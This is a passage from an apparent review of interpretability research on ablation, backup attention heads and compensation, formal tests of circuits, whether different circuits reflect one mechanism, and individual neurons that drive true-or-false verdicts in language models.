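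Researchers had suspected that such backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla 7B has them too and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may be more robust to ablation than unimportant ones, so a small effect from ablation is poor evidence that a component doesn't matter.

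Compensation seems to weaken as models grow, at least on one task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They removed a similar amount of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models and measured the right name's lead over the wrong one, in logits. They then repeated the experiment while holding the main compensating heads at their normal outputs.

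| Model | Contribution removed | Drop in the lead | Drop with compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, the lead did not fall at all. In the three larger ones, it fell by between 54% and 68% of the removed contribution. The last column shows that the larger models also compensate, but only partly. More heads can also be involved in larger models. In Pythia-1B, one head provided at least 90% of the positive response, while in Pythia-12B it took 34 heads.

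Single ablations may therefore be more misleading in small models, which researchers study most often. But size isn't the only factor, because Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the lost score and Pythia-6.9B, which is similar in size, restored only about 32%. The two studies used different tasks, and one ablated whole attention layers while the other ablated selected heads.

Part of the difference between the Pythia models comes from heads that lower the score of a name the model is about to give. These heads normally reduce the right name's lead by 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M and by 0.2 in Pythia-12B. When the retrieving heads stop working, these heads suppress less, which can restore more of the lead in the smaller model.

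Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation in general is an opposing force already at work in the intact model. Their task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. Instead of deleting the neurons that carry the verdict, they varied the strength λ of the neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). A later component's contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

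contribution = c + γλ

If a component only switched on after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the component opposes the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well, although a smooth curve could have fitted too. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose directions favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not apply to other components.

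Opposing components may be active on the same prompts as the components they oppose, so a scan for hallucination could report both kinds as hits. Suppressing an opposing component would make the model hallucinate more.

### Removing several components together

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find backup components without testing every combination. On the task with John and Mary, removing three main heads from the small GPT-2 reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight known backup heads nearly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

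The method measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, once in the intact network and once with the three main heads already removed. It then ranks the heads by how much the effect grew. The AUC for identifying the eight backups was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

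They also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact network, whether a researcher looks at its activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it. An association scan can therefore miss such a backup however many prompts it uses.

The computation needed grows only with the number of candidates, but the researcher has to know the main components first, which a scan could identify. The evidence is weaker for components other than the known backups. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests across four mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.123.

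### Formal tests of circuits

A circuit is a more specific claim than a list of hits, because it names the connections between components as well as the components themselves. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests for one:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse.
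- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into networks and four that researchers had found in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
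|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The task with John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the network's connections, so they contain parts relevant to the task. They also contain parts the task doesn't need, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the circuit for John and Mary, and about half from the one for dates, with little change in how well they matched the model. Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence, because it means only that the test detected no difference or no relationship, and the study didn't measure how often the tests miss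 one.

Removing a set of components can also mislead, because a large effect doesn't prove that the set is complete or that it works alone. For the last two tasks, patching every connection in the model with activations from altered prompts did less damage than patching only the circuit's connections.

### Whether different circuits are different explanations

If two searches return different components, the model may have two mechanisms, or the searches may have found different parts of one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to produce D. They kept the task the same but drew the words from one of four bands, based on how common the words were in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran three searches for each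 of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

Most of the variation between circuits was unrelated to how common the words were. Circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.37 to 0.76 between their connections, depending on the model, and repeated searches within the same band gave only slightly higher values, 0.39 to 0.80.

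Each condition's circuit also worked on the other conditions' words. Connections that appeared in only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% of the amount they improved it on their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap left by the connections common to all five. When Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped internal states between prompts from different bands in those models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time.

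To check that their tests could detect two real mechanisms, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the result for the copying task much more convincing. Transfer between word bands was also high on a second task, matching a verb to its subject. However, both tasks are simple, and the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

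So two different sets of components can reflect the same mechanism. Researchers should first test whether each set also works on the data used to find the other. Experiments like these would be needed to show a shared mechanism for the H-Neurons lists from NQ-Open and BioASQ, which had no neurons in common.

Accuracy also depended on whether the researchers kept whole components or only selected connections. When they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the core common to all five conditions, the core's accuracy was 0.51 to 0.99, depending on the model. When they kept only the selected connections, it was 0.12 to 0.62. A scan of whole components doesn't distinguish between their connections, so its hits may seem to explain a behaviour even when much of that behaviour depends on connections that nobody has identified.

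### When a few components are enough

Some behaviours do depend heavily on a few components. Ahmad and colleagues found one neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two in each of three other models, with a large effect on the true-or-false verdict. They gave these neurons the activations they would have had on a matching statement with the opposite answer, which reduced the right verdict's lead over the wrong one by 52.7% to 56.6%. Because this reverses the neurons' signal instead of only removing it, doing the same to the whole model would have turned the lead into an equally large deficit, a change of 200%. The neurons therefore account for 26% to 28% of the possible change, which is remarkable for one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands.

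Arora and colleagues found that changing one neuron usually made Llama name a state instead of its capital. Steering with the toxic persona latent was enough to make GPT-4o give malicious answers. But a component can be enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. Asiaee needed only three heads to recover almost all of the difference on the task with John and Mary, yet when Gong and colleagues removed three heads, the lead fell by only 11%. The two studies may have used different heads, but both results could hold for the same ones, because backup heads can take over when the main heads are missing.

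The verdict neurons are encouraging for association scans. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed them because their activations separated true from false statements most sharply, and later confirmed their effect by intervening. Gurnee and colleagues found no such neuron, but their models only read the statements, whereas Ahmad and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict. The verdict neurons may therefore represent the coming answer rather than truth. A scan for hallucination in free text has no single answer word to use, and the cause of hallucination may be spread much more widely through the network.
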